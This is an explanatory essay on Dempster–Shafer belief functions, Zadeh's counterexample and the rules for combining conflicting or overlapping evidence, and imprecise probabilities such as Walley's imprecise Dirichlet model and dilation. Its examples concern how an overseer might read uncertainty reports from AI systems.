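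In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl interprets Bel(A) as the probability that the available evidence proves A. He objects that people usually want a larger number, the probability that A is true. An engineer diagnosing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that nothing else could explain the fault. Pearl allows that some questions are about necessity. The manager of a building project, for example, might ask how likely it is that shortages will force a change of design. An overseer who approves only changes that the evidence shows to be safe is asking a similar question. A belief of 0 in "no outage" is a useful report for that purpose, but it would be badly wrong as an estimate of the chance of success.

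Pearl also showed that beliefs can mislead someone who acts on them directly. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter will guess by tossing a fair coin. Neither result of the toss guarantees that Peter will be right, so the belief that Paul will win is 0. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, one result guarantees a win, so the belief rises to 1/2. The same happens if he learns that it is turkey. Someone who bet according to these beliefs would pay to learn the filling, although the chance of winning is 1/2 whichever it is.

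A puzzle about three prisoners shows a more serious problem for reporting ignorance, which is that the belief interval can become too narrow. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will go free, and the guard names Carl. If Art is the condemned man, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl, and Art doesn't know how the guard would choose. If the guard would always name Carl in that case, Art's chance of dying is now 1/2. If the guard would always name Bob, then naming Carl means Bob will die, and Art's chance is 0. The evidence therefore supports a range from 0 to 1/2. But the belief-function calculation removes the mass on Carl's death and raises the other two masses from 1/3 to 1/2, so belief and plausibility for Art's death are both exactly 1/2. Art's report now looks like System A's, although he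 still knows nothing about the guard's habits. Pearl concluded that the gap between belief and plausibility does not measure ignorance.

Shafer replied that "probability of provability" suggests a proof that recurs with a fixed frequency. Betty's statement, if reliable, proves that a tree fell on this occasion, but someone who listened to such witnesses for a lifetime wouldn't have proof 90% of the time that a tree fell on the car. Shafer also rejected the idea that belief is a lower bound on some true probability. He argued that no such probability exists without relevant frequencies, and that inventing one would let speculation outweigh a small amount of real evidence. The prisoners example violates a requirement of Dempster's rule, that nobody has selected the information in a systematically biased way, because the guard was always going to leave out Art's name. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning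 gives the same misleading 1/2 if Art ignores how the guard chose the answer.

In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl answered that the proofs in question always start from the evidence actually observed, so nothing implies that they recur. Shafer's defence also relied on distinguishing lasting from one-off links between evidence and answers, a distinction Pearl found hard to define or test. Pearl then extended the puzzle so that Art asks 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and all of them name Carl. The obvious explanation is that they could not name Bob because Bob is the one who will die, but the belief-function calculation still gives Art and Bob 1/2 each.

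Pearl also discusses another low number that Smets had defended. Each of three possible killers independently picks a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife otherwise, and nobody knows how the actual killer will be chosen. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, because a gun is guaranteed only if all three pick one. Smets justified this by imagining that someone who prefers knives might choose the killer after seeing the weapons. Pearl asked what happens if the killer is known to be chosen before the weapons are picked. The chance of a gun is then 0.2 however the killer is chosen, and Pearl saw no way to represent that information in a belief function.

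The dispute shows that belief intervals have a narrower use than they appear to. Shafer's conditions explain why the prisoner calculation fails, but nothing in the resulting interval of [1/2, 1/2] shows that the conditions were violated. An overseer can take a wide interval as a sign that the evidence proves little, but can be reassured by a narrow one only if they also know how the evidence was selected and what the calculation left out.

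### From beliefs to decisions

Belief intervals often don't determine a choice. Suppose an overseer calculates the expected value of approving a change, first with all the uncommitted mass assigned to an outage and then with all of it assigned to success. With the $10,000 stakes used earlier, approval is worth between −$10,000 and $10,000 for B, and between about −$20 and $20 for A. The ranges preserve the difference between the systems, but both include zero, the value of blocking, so neither determines whether to approve the change.

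Smets's solution was to keep beliefs and decisions on separate levels. Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, use belief functions at a "credal" level, where a person holds beliefs, and probabilities at a "pignistic" level, where the person acts on them. The second name comes from *pignus*, Latin for a bet. The pignistic transformation connects the levels by splitting each mass equally among the members of its set:

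BetP(x) = the sum of m(X)/|X| over all sets X that contain x

Here |X| is the number of answers in X. In the jaundice example, hepatitis gets half of 0.6 and a quarter of 0.4, for a total of 0.4. Cirrhosis also gets 0.4, and gallstones and cancer get 0.1 each.

*Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013, first published in 1990) derives the equal split from a consistency condition. Suppose a random device decides which of two problems a person will face. The person can convert each belief function into probabilities and then average them, or average the belief functions first and then convert the result. Smets requires both methods to give the same probabilities. Only one transformation satisfies this condition along with some milder ones, such as ignoring the labels on the answers. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility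 theory must also accept the consistency condition.

The pignistic transformation again gives the two systems the same probability of an outage, 50%. A's is 0.499 + 0.002/2, and B's is 0 + 1/2. The equal split also brings back the principle of indifference. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, a 2018 review, points out that adding detail to the frame changes the result. If outages are divided into two kinds, B's pignistic probability of an outage rises to 67%. Smets answered that the decision-maker must first choose a "betting frame", but someone with no evidence has little basis for choosing one.

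Cobb and Shenoy prefer to make each answer's probability proportional to its plausibility, which they argue is more faithful to what belief functions mean. In the jaundice example this gives about 0.36 each for hepatitis and cirrhosis and 0.14 each for the other two. It also gives 50% each for A and B, and 67% for B once the outage splits in two. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) notes that Smets's method has no setting for a person's attitude to ambiguity. Anyone who followed it would be indifferent between Ellsberg's urns.

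Shafer rejected the pignistic step because he thought people should not pretend to have evidence just to make their decisions look tidier. Pearl asked why anyone should maintain a detailed belief function that must be converted to an ordinary probability before it can guide action. One reason is that the uncommitted mass shows whether trials are worth running first, as in the test-server example. Overseers lose that information if the system reports only the pignistic probability.

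### The number of subsets

A frame of n answers has 2^n subsets, and a mass function can assign a different number to each. The jaundice frame has 16 subsets, but a frame of 20 answers has more than a million. Gordon and Shortliffe considered a program like INTERNIST-1, which covered about 600 diseases. A patient may have several diseases at once, so the mutually exclusive answers would be the 2^600 possible combinations of diseases, and the frame would have 2^(2^600) subsets.

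Practical systems avoid this by restricting which sets can receive mass. Each of MYCIN's rules supported or opposed a single organism, and for such rules Gordon and Shortliffe describe a method, due to Jeffrey Barnett, whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of answers. They also recognised that the restriction would lose useful information, since physicians often know an organism's family but not its species, and choose a treatment on that basis. Subjective logic's basic form has the same limitation because it puts mass only on single answers and on the whole frame. It needs just n + 1 masses for n answers, but it cannot express "hepatitis or cirrhosis, with no indication which".

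Some common kinds of partial knowledge do not fit any mass function. Pearl gives the example of two events that each have a probability of 1/2, when nothing is known about how often they occur together. Suppose the events are a database failure and a network failure. Each of the four combinations of failure and success could have a probability of 0, so each must get a belief of 0. But "database failure", "no database failure", "network failure" and "no network failure" must each get a belief of 1/2. Each of these claims is a set of two combinations, and since the single combinations have no mass, each set needs its own mass of 1/2. The four masses would then add up to 2, but the masses in a mass function must add up to 1.

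## Zadeh's counterexample and the combination of conflicting evidence

An overseer often has reports from several sources and needs a single conclusion. Dempster's rule combines two mass functions, m₁ and m₂, in four steps:

1. Multiply every mass in m₁ by every mass in m₂.
2. Assign each product to the intersection of the two sets, meaning the answers they have in common.
3. Discard the products whose sets have no answer in common. The total discarded is the conflict, K.
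4. Divide the remaining masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again.

As a formula, for every non-empty set A:

m(A) = (the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all X and Y whose intersection is A) / (1 − K)

In the jaundice example, one finding put 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and 0.4 on the whole frame. Suppose a second, independent finding counts against hepatitis, putting 0.7 on the other three diseases and 0.3 on the frame. Cirrhosis is the only disease in both of the smaller sets, so it gets 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. The set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets 0.18, the set of three diseases gets 0.28, and 0.12 stays on the frame. Neither finding alone supports cirrhosis specifically, but the two together do. Every pair of sets overlaps, so K is 0 and the last two steps change nothing.

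The rule also handles an uninformed source well. System B assigns all its mass to the frame, and the intersection of the frame with any set is that set, so combining B's report with System A's leaves A's report unchanged. Averaging the two would widen A's interval from [0.499, 0.501] to about [0.25, 0.75].

### Two doctors and a tumour

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy-set theory, published an example in which the rule seems to go badly wrong. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and tumour 0.01. The products are:

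| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

K is 0.9999, which leaves 0.0001 for a tumour. Dividing that by 1 − K gives 1, so under the rule a tumour is certain, although each doctor thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million. If both had given it exactly 0, K would be 1 and the result would be undefined, because the rule would divide 0 by 0.

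Given only the combined report, an overseer would see a belief interval of [1, 1] for a tumour, with no uncommitted mass. Two doctors who were both certain of a tumour would produce the same report. It therefore gives the overseer no reason to order another test, even though the doctors in Zadeh's example disagree almost completely.

Zadeh blamed the rescaling. He imagined a defence minister who asks experts where a foreign submarine is hiding. Suppose two of ten experts place it in a particular bay and the other eight say it does not exist. If the minister discards the eight opinions and rescales the remaining two, the result is certainty that the submarine is in the bay.

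### Zeros as vetoes

Rolf Haenni, another computer scientist, argued in 2005 that the fault lies in the inputs, not the rule. The first doctor divides all the mass between meningitis and a tumour, so the plausibility of concussion is 0, which amounts to declaring it impossible. The second doctor rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, accepts that the patient has a tumour if both doctors are fully reliable and their evidence is independent.

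Multiplying the doctors' probabilities for each disease and rescaling gives the same answer as Dempster's rule. If both doctors started from the same prior and their evidence is independent given the disease, Bayes' theorem also requires dividing each product by the disease's prior probability. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, therefore object that Dempster's rule departs from Bayes' theorem whenever the prior is informative. They are right in general, but here the products for meningitis and concussion are both 0, so the tumour gets all the probability whatever its prior, unless that prior was 0.

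The certainty depends entirely on those zeros. Suppose each doctor moves 0.01 from the favoured disease to the one given zero, so that the first gives 0.98 to meningitis and 0.01 to each of the others. Combining the reports then gives about 0.497 each to meningitis and concussion, and about 0.005 to a tumour, down from 1.

Statisticians guard against this with Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything logically possible. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, suggests doing the equivalent for belief functions by leaving a little mass on the whole frame, even for a coin that looks fair. Daniel adds that the zeros may come from an error in turning opinions into numbers. The doctor who favoured concussion might have meant 0.89 for concussion, 0.01 for a tumour and 0.10 uncommitted. The other might have meant 0.80 for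 meningitis, 0.01 for a tumour, 0.05 for "meningitis or tumour" and 0.14 uncommitted. Dempster's rule then gives 0.55 to concussion, 0.35 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour.

*DSmT*, a paper on a rival theory of combination, replies that Haenni solved a different problem by letting a patient have several of the diseases at once, whereas Zadeh's diagnoses exclude one another. That is a fair criticism of one of Haenni's models, but it does not affect the argument about vetoes.

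Dezert and colleagues think another example is more damaging. One doctor assigns a mass of 0.6 to a tumour and 0.4 to {tumour, concussion}. The other assigns 0.5 to {tumour, concussion}, 0.2 to meningitis and 0.3 to the whole frame. The combined report is identical to the first doctor's, however the second doctor divides the mass among those three sets, as long as meningitis doesn't get all of it. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, call this the rule's "dictatorial power".

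A veto explains this case too. The first doctor has excluded meningitis, and the rest of the second doctor's evidence adds nothing to what the first already takes as certain. But the conflict K is only 0.2, so an overseer watching for high conflict would not notice that the second doctor's evidence had no effect on the result. Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, propose a replacement rule for such cases, but it still gives meningitis a value of 0.

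Haenni's defence explains the result, but an overseer could still be misled. Software can easily produce an exact zero, for example by rounding down a tiny probability, and the combined report doesn't show that a zero decided the outcome.

### Discounting the sources

A doctor who declares a disease impossible may be wrong, and Shafer's theory allows for that by discounting the doctor's report. If a source has a probability α of being unreliable, discounting multiplies each of its masses by 1 − α and adds α to the mass on the whole frame. With α at 10%, the first doctor's report becomes 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 uncommitted. The table shows the result of discounting both doctors equally and then applying Dempster's rule.

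| Chance that each doctor is unreliable | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.007 | 0.333 |

Allowing even a 1% chance of unreliability removes the absurd diagnosis, but it doesn't reveal the disagreement, because the rule still discards the conflict and rescales what remains. At 10%, the report gives meningitis and concussion equal support and leaves only 0.053 uncommitted. By the formula from subjective logic, a record of about 36 cases would leave the same amount. The report therefore looks like fairly strong evidence for an even chance between the two diagnoses, even though its two sources contradict each other.

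The same calculation can produce a much clearer warning. Before the doctors report, the chance that both are reliable is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Their reports can both be right only if each points to a tumour, and accounting for this lowers the chance that both are reliable to 0.04%. An overseer would want to know that at least one source is almost certainly wrong, but the combined mass function does not include the 0.04% figure.

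Someone also has to choose α. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory determines in advance whether to trust the rule's result, and that discounting cannot prevent every problem. An auditor can estimate α for an AI system with a long record of checked reports, but can only guess it for a new system. The table shows how much the uncommitted mass depends on α.

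### Keeping the conflict in the report

Smets's transferable belief model removes the rescaling and leaves the conflict on the empty set, so combining the opinions of Zadeh's doctors gives 0.0001 to a tumour and 0.9999 to the empty set. The model allows this because its frame is open, which means it may not contain the true answer. The patient might have a fourth disease that neither doctor considered. An overseer can therefore treat a large mass on the empty set as a possible sign that the list of answers is incomplete.

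The warning is ambiguous, however, because an unreliable doctor or a mix-up between two patients' charts could produce the same 0.9999. Mass also builds up on the empty set when sources agree, so an overseer can't treat K as a simple measure of disagreement. Two systems that both give A's report, with 0.499 on each answer, have a conflict of about 0.5, because the rule counts "outage" from one and "no outage" from the other as a contradiction. Ten doctors who all give 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a tumour have a conflict of 0.65.

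*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) argues that Smets only postpones the problem. The pignistic transformation, which turns masses into betting probabilities, first divides them by 1 minus the mass on the empty set. The betting probability of a tumour is therefore 100%, as under Dempster's rule. This is a serious objection if software acts on the betting probabilities automatically, but a person who first sees the mass of 0.9999 on the empty set can stop and investigate.

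Other researchers moved the conflict to sets inside the frame. Ronald Yager's rule treats it as ignorance and adds it to the whole frame. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assign each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, on the assumption that at least one of the sources is right. If one doctor says meningitis and the other says concussion, their product goes to {meningitis, concussion}. The belief intervals for Zadeh's example are:

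| Method | Where the conflict goes | Meningitis | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Removed by rescaling | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Dempster, after 10% discounting | Removed by rescaling | [0.47, 0.52] | [0.01, 0.06] |
| Smets | Empty set | [0, 0] | [0.0001, 0.0001] |
| Yager | Whole frame | [0, 0.9999] | [0.0001, 1] |
| Dubois and Prade | Unions of answers | [0, 0.99] | [0.0001, 0.0199] |

Yager's rule makes the disagreement obvious but loses the one point on which the doctors agree, that a tumour is unlikely. It even gives a tumour the highest plausibility of the three diseases. Dubois and Prade's rule preserves that agreement and gives the most useful report in the table for this example. It assigns a belief of 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" without favouring either, so a physician would know to look for a test that distinguishes them.

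### The order of the evidence

Dempster's rule and Smets's version give the same result in whatever order the reports arrive. Most alternatives do not, as Denœux points out, and the difference can be large. Suppose a third doctor gives the same report as the first, 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a tumour. If a program using Yager's rule combines the two disagreeing doctors first, almost all the mass goes to the frame. Adding the third report then gives a result nearly identical to that report, with a belief in meningitis of 0.99. If the program combines the two agreeing doctors first and adds the dissenter last, the belief in meningitis is 0, and 0.98 of the mass is on the frame, which represents near-total ignorance.

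A program can avoid this by storing all the reports and moving the conflict to the frame only after combining them. For these three doctors, that puts more than 0.9999 on the frame, so the two-to-one majority barely affects the result. Under Yager's rule, any strong dissent has this effect, and further reports cannot undo it.

Another option, the disjunctive rule, assigns every product to the union of the two sets, whether or not they conflict. It assumes only that at least one source is reliable, and the order of the reports doesn't matter. But the union of any set with the whole frame is the whole frame, so combining A's report with B's would give total ignorance, and a single uninformed source would erase everything the others reported.

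### A dispute without a test

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter by designing an electronic circuit with three lamps, one for each diagnosis, and two branches, one for each doctor. They used a milder version of Zadeh's example, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. The first branch sent 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis lamp and 3.6 through the tumour lamp. The second sent the same currents through the concussion and tumour lamps. With both branches on, the currents through the meningitis, concussion and tumour lamps were in the proportions 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and Dezert and colleagues concluded that this clearly invalidated Dempster's rule. But currents from two branches add up, so the circuit was bound to average the two doctors' probabilities, and it does not show that their evidence should be combined that way.

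Dezert and colleagues favour rules that divide each conflicting product between the two answers in proportion to their original masses. One of these rules gives 0.486 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.028 to a tumour. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) recommends another rule of this kind, which gives 0.4999 to each of two diagnoses in its version of the example. These results match most people's intuition that a tumour is unlikely, but they leave little or no mass uncommitted, so they present conflict between sources as an almost exactly even chance. An overseer could not distinguish that report from one based on a long record of cases split evenly between the two diagnoses.

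Defenders of the original approach rely on mathematical arguments. In *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, Pichon and Denœux (2010) require that a report of complete ignorance leave any other report unchanged. They prove that, within the family of rules they consider, Smets's version adds the least unsupported belief. They also acknowledge that rules with weaker foundations can be useful in practice, for example for combining classifier outputs. Daniel's more practical advice is that Dempster's rule is sound when the sources are reliable and independent, even if they conflict, and that its results are only partly justified when these conditions hold only partly, even if the sources agree.

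Finding out which rule helps people make better decisions would require many cases with known outcomes, not just intuition about one patient or a list of desirable properties. Until such evidence exists, an overseer is safer seeing the separate reports and the conflict between them than only a combined figure. Denœux mentions a similar proposal, in which a large conflict triggers a search for its cause and a revision of the assumptions behind the reports.

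### Sources that share evidence

Zadeh's example concerns disagreement, but Dempster's rule can give equally misleading results when sources agree. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that his original book required the sources to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Dempster had already excluded the opinions of people with overlapping experience. In one of Daniel's examples, a physician takes two X-rays in the same session in case one is blurred. The two images count as a single piece of evidence, as do the news reports that repeated one telephone interview. An X-ray and a laboratory test can count as two pieces.

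Two AI systems trained on the same data resemble the two X-rays. Suppose each assigns a belief of 0.9 to the claim that a software change is safe and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, which is the chance that its evidence is worthless. Dempster's rule combines them into a belief of 0.99 with 0.01 uncommitted. This is correct if the two systems fail independently. But if 0.08 of each system's 0.1 is the chance that the shared training data is misleading, both systems fail together at least 8% of the time, and the belief should be only about 0.92. The rule then understates the uncommitted mass by a factor of eight. With ten such systems, it leaves one part in ten billion uncommitted, although the shared data could still mislead all ten.

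K is 0 in this example, so a check for conflict would not detect a problem. Systems that share data tend to agree whether they are right or wrong, which also limits the use of disagreement among language models as a sign of ignorance. Independent sources can agree too. Daniel imagines three people working out the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910 from a forecast, a postcard and a photograph. If all three indicate sunshine, the people may hold identical beliefs on independent grounds. An overseer can't tell from the numbers alone whether the evidence overlaps, so they have to know where it came from.

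Shafer handles overlapping evidence by re-sorting it into independent items. For the two AI systems, the soundness of the shared data would be one item, and whatever is specific to each system would be a separate item. The 0.92 above comes from this method, which works only if someone can estimate the overlap. Denœux proposed the cautious rule for cases where nobody can. Under this rule, combining a report with itself leaves it unchanged, so two systems that each support a claim to degree 0.9 still give 0.9. The drawback is that the rule also gives 0.9 when the two systems' evidence is independent and together justifies 0.99.

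The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has a way to decide whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesians also have to judge independence when they choose their model. A Bayesian model does make the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it, but they cannot learn from the formalism that two companies bought the same training data.

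Shafer's condition also requires the frame to be detailed enough to represent how the bodies of evidence interact. Suppose two systems assess a new software change, each using a separate record of 1,000 past changes, 600 of which caused an outage. Pooling the records gives 1,200 outages in 2,000 changes, or 60%. Dempster's rule, applied to the frame {outage, no outage}, gives 69% because it treats the two reports as separate clues about the new change that reinforce each other. But both records are evidence about how often such changes fail, and a second record with the same rate is no reason to raise the estimate. Combining them correctly would require a frame that includes the possible outage rates as well as the two outcomes.

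## Imprecise probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with the evidence. Unlike a mass function, it can represent a case where the database and the network each fail with probability 1/2 but nobody knows how often they fail together. The set contains every distribution in which each fails half the time. In some of these distributions the two always fail together, and in others they never do. The probability that both fail therefore ranges from 0 to 1/2, and the probability that at least one fails ranges from 1/2 to 1.

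The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of a claim equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds a complete set of ordinary probabilities. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' theorem, and the smallest and largest results become the new bounds.

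For the three prisoners, this procedure gives the correct bounds of 0 and 1/2 on Art's chance of dying, whereas the belief-function calculation gave exactly 1/2. If the guard names Carl with probability q when Art is the condemned man, then Art's chance of dying once the guard has named Carl is q/(1 + q). This ranges from 0 to 1/2 because the committee includes every q from 0 to 1.

Belief functions are a special case of lower probabilities. A mass function determines a credal set, which contains every distribution that can be made by dividing each mass among the answers in its set. The belief in a claim is its lower probability, and the plausibility is its upper probability. The conversion does not always work in reverse. For example, reproducing the bounds for the database and the network would require some negative masses, which a mass function cannot have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of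 Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* states the extra condition that belief functions satisfy, called infinite monotonicity, which rules out negative masses. The two theories also update differently, as the prisoners example shows.

### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted these bounds as buying and selling prices in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). For a ticket that pays $100 if a software change causes an outage, the lower probability sets the highest price at which a person would buy, and the upper probability sets the lowest price at which they would sell. Someone relying on System A's interval of [0.499, 0.501] would buy for up to $49.90 and sell for $50.10 or more. With System B's [0, 1], they would pay nothing and sell only for the full $100. *Imprecise Probability I* likens the gap between the two prices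 to the bid–ask spread in a market.

A person with a single probability has no such gap and should be willing to take at least one side of the bet at any price. Defenders of imprecise probabilities think someone with no evidence should be free to refuse both sides. The prices still have to be consistent. Someone who would pay $60 for a ticket on "outage" and $60 for a ticket on "no outage" would spend $120 to receive a guaranteed $100, so the lower probabilities of a claim and its negation cannot add up to more than 1.

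The width of the interval is the amount by which they fall short of 1, which is 0.002 for A, 1 for B and 0 for any single probability. Walley tentatively suggested width as a measure of how much evidence is missing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails. Their testimony is evidence, but it may leave the interval wide. A Bayesian would instead report a probability's resilience, which is how little it would change given new evidence.

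### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Deriving an interval from 1,000 past changes requires choosing a credal set. Walley (1996) proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model for this purpose, illustrating it with a bag of marbles whose colours are unknown.

A Dirichlet prior, or a Beta prior when there are only two outcomes, acts like a collection of imaginary past cases. Call the number of imaginary cases s and the fraction of them that were outages t. After n real changes, of which n₁ caused an outage, the estimate for the next change is (n₁ + s × t)/(n + s). An ordinary Bayesian has to pick a value for t. Walley's model fixes s but admits every t between 0 and 1, which gives these bounds:

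lower probability = n₁/(n + s)

upper probability = (n₁ + s)/(n + s)

With s = 2, A's interval is 500/1,002 to 502/1,002, or [0.499, 0.501]. B's is [0, 1], which becomes [1/3, 1] after one outage. Subjective logic produces the same numbers, and again they are not meant as a range that probably contains the long-run outage rate.

Because the model is about outage rates, it also handles the two records of 600 outages in 1,000 changes, which Dempster's rule combined into a misleading 69%. If the records are separate, the overseer adds the counts and gets the interval [0.599, 0.600].

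The interval for an event does not depend on how anyone divides up the other possibilities. In Walley's example, one of the first six marbles drawn is red. With s = 2, the probability that the next is red is between 1/8 and 3/8, however many other colours there might be. A Bayesian who treats all mixtures of colours as equally likely gets 0.25 if the colours are listed as "red" and "not red", 0.22 if the list has three colours and 0.125 if it has ten.

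Walley's model can also cover an outcome missing from the original list. If none of A's 1,000 changes corrupted customer records, the probability that the next change will corrupt them is between 0 and 2/1,002 (about 0.2%). For B, it is between 0 and 1. A's low figure is justified only if someone would have noticed the corruption, because a failure that nobody looks for also has a count of zero.

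### How fast the interval narrows

The width of the interval is s/(n + s), so s is the number of cases needed to halve the initial width (Bernard 2006, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*). The choice of s matters a great deal for B and hardly at all for A.

| s | A | B after one outage | B after ten outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.4995, 0.5005] | [0.50, 1] | [0.91, 1] |
| 2 | [0.499, 0.501] | [0.33, 1] | [0.83, 1] |
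| 10 | [0.495, 0.505] | [0.09, 1] | [0.50, 1] |

When s is close to 0, a single outage makes the next one look almost certain, while a very large s keeps the interval close to [0, 1] whatever happens. Walley recommended a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). With two outcomes, setting s = 2 makes the credal set include the flat prior behind Laplace's rule.

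Bernard argues for s = 1 because it covers the range of results that standard methods give. Suppose a process succeeds in eight of ten trials, and the question is whether its true success rate is above 1/2. Conventional significance tests give p-values from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on the rule for stopping the trials and on how the test counts borderline results. Bayesian calculations with the usual priors put the probability that the rate is 1/2 or less within the same range. The imprecise model with s = 1 gives exactly that range for this probability. An overseer who required a figure below 0.05 could see from the range that whether the process meets the requirement depends on the method.

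These arguments do not make s = 1 or s = 2 right for every problem. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies events in which one cause disables several backup components at once. Such events are rare, so many counts are zero. Suppose engineers expect 10% of failures to be of a certain kind, and none of the first 18 failures is of that kind. With s = 2, the estimate drops to 1%, which is a large change for so few cases. The paper concludes that zero counts lower the estimate too quickly when s = 2.

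Its alternative lets both s and t vary within limits that an expert supplies, so the interval also widens when the data contradict the expert. Suppose the expert puts t between 0.1 and 0.2 and s between 2 and 20. If 3 of the next 20 cases are of the kind in question, the interval is [0.125, 0.175]. If 10 of the 20 are, it is [0.30, 0.47], more than three times as wide with the same number of cases.

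### Why total ignorance blocks learning

If the committee included every possible prior, and not just those of strength s, no amount of evidence would narrow the interval. Suppose changes of B's kind fail either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the committee includes every prior probability between 0 and 1 for the 90% rate. Each outage multiplies the odds on the 90% rate by 9. Ten outages multiply them by about 3.5 billion, which brings a member who started at odds of 1 to 3.5 billion only to even odds. Other members started even lower, and the committee's probabilities for the 90% rate still fill the whole range from 0 to 1.

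Walley accepted this result. He thought a completely uninformative model was a fair picture of complete ignorance but had little practical use. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concluded that complete ignorance of this kind is never a legitimate state of belief. Others propose removing any committee member whose prior made the observed evidence extremely improbable, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet worked this out in detail.

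The imprecise Dirichlet model can learn because it does not represent complete ignorance. With no data, it gives [0, 1] for the probability that the next change fails, but narrower bounds for some questions about the next two changes. With s = 2, the probability that exactly one of them fails is at most 1/3, whereas two tosses of a fair coin differ with probability 1/2. The model therefore assumes that changes tend to turn out alike, although B's interval of [0, 1] does not show this. This assumption lets one outage count as evidence about the next change.

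*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that this compromise, which Walley called near-ignorance, can fail when observations contain errors, even very rare ones. The credal set includes priors that put almost all their probability on an outage rate of 0. If records are perfect, one outage rules out a rate of 0, so these priors have to change. But if the monitoring software mislabels 1% of changes, every recorded outage could be a mistake, and a prior with enough of its probability on 0 will barely change. In the same way, recorded successes will barely change a prior with enough of its probability on a rate of 1. A's interval would then be [0, 1] after 1,000 cases, the same as B's.

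Real records always contain some errors, so A's interval depends on ignoring them. For a single ordinary prior, a tiny error rate makes almost no difference. Piatti and colleagues recommend developing models that start from weak beliefs but not near-ignorance. In practice, someone has to exclude the most extreme priors and justify the cut-off.

### Dilation

More evidence can also make an interval wider. The philosopher Roger White gave an example in 2010. You know nothing about a claim X. Someone who knows whether it is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. They write the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then toss the coin. Before you look, your probability of heads is exactly 0.5. The coin lands with "X" showing.

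The coin has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. A committee member who gives X a probability of x now gives heads the probability

(x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x

You know nothing about X, so x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the interval for heads has spread from [0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1]. If the coin had landed with "not X" showing, each member's probability of heads would be 1 − x, and the interval would again be [0, 1]. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this spreading, called dilation, mathematically in 1993.

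White thought dilation showed a flaw in imprecise probabilities. He argued that if you know your interval will be [0, 1] whichever side you see, it should already be [0, 1]. But the coin is fair, and seeing a label you can't interpret hardly seems a reason to lose confidence in even odds.

The philosopher James Joyce replied (2010) that dilation is correct. The label is evidence about heads for anyone who doesn't give X a probability of exactly 1/2, but someone who knows nothing about X can't tell whether it favours heads or tails. The two possible results also leave the committee in different states, even though the intervals match. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads after seeing "X" and to 0.1 after seeing "not X". If you later learn that X is true, you can be certain of heads in the first case and of tails in the second.

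Joyce's reply is convincing about the credal set, but it shows a weakness in reporting only the interval. An overseer who sees [0, 1] can't tell that one more fact would answer the question, or which fact it is. A sudden widening also doesn't show that a system has malfunctioned or lost data. The interval was originally [0.5, 0.5] because of what you knew about coins, and it widened because the question became tied to another one about which you know nothing.

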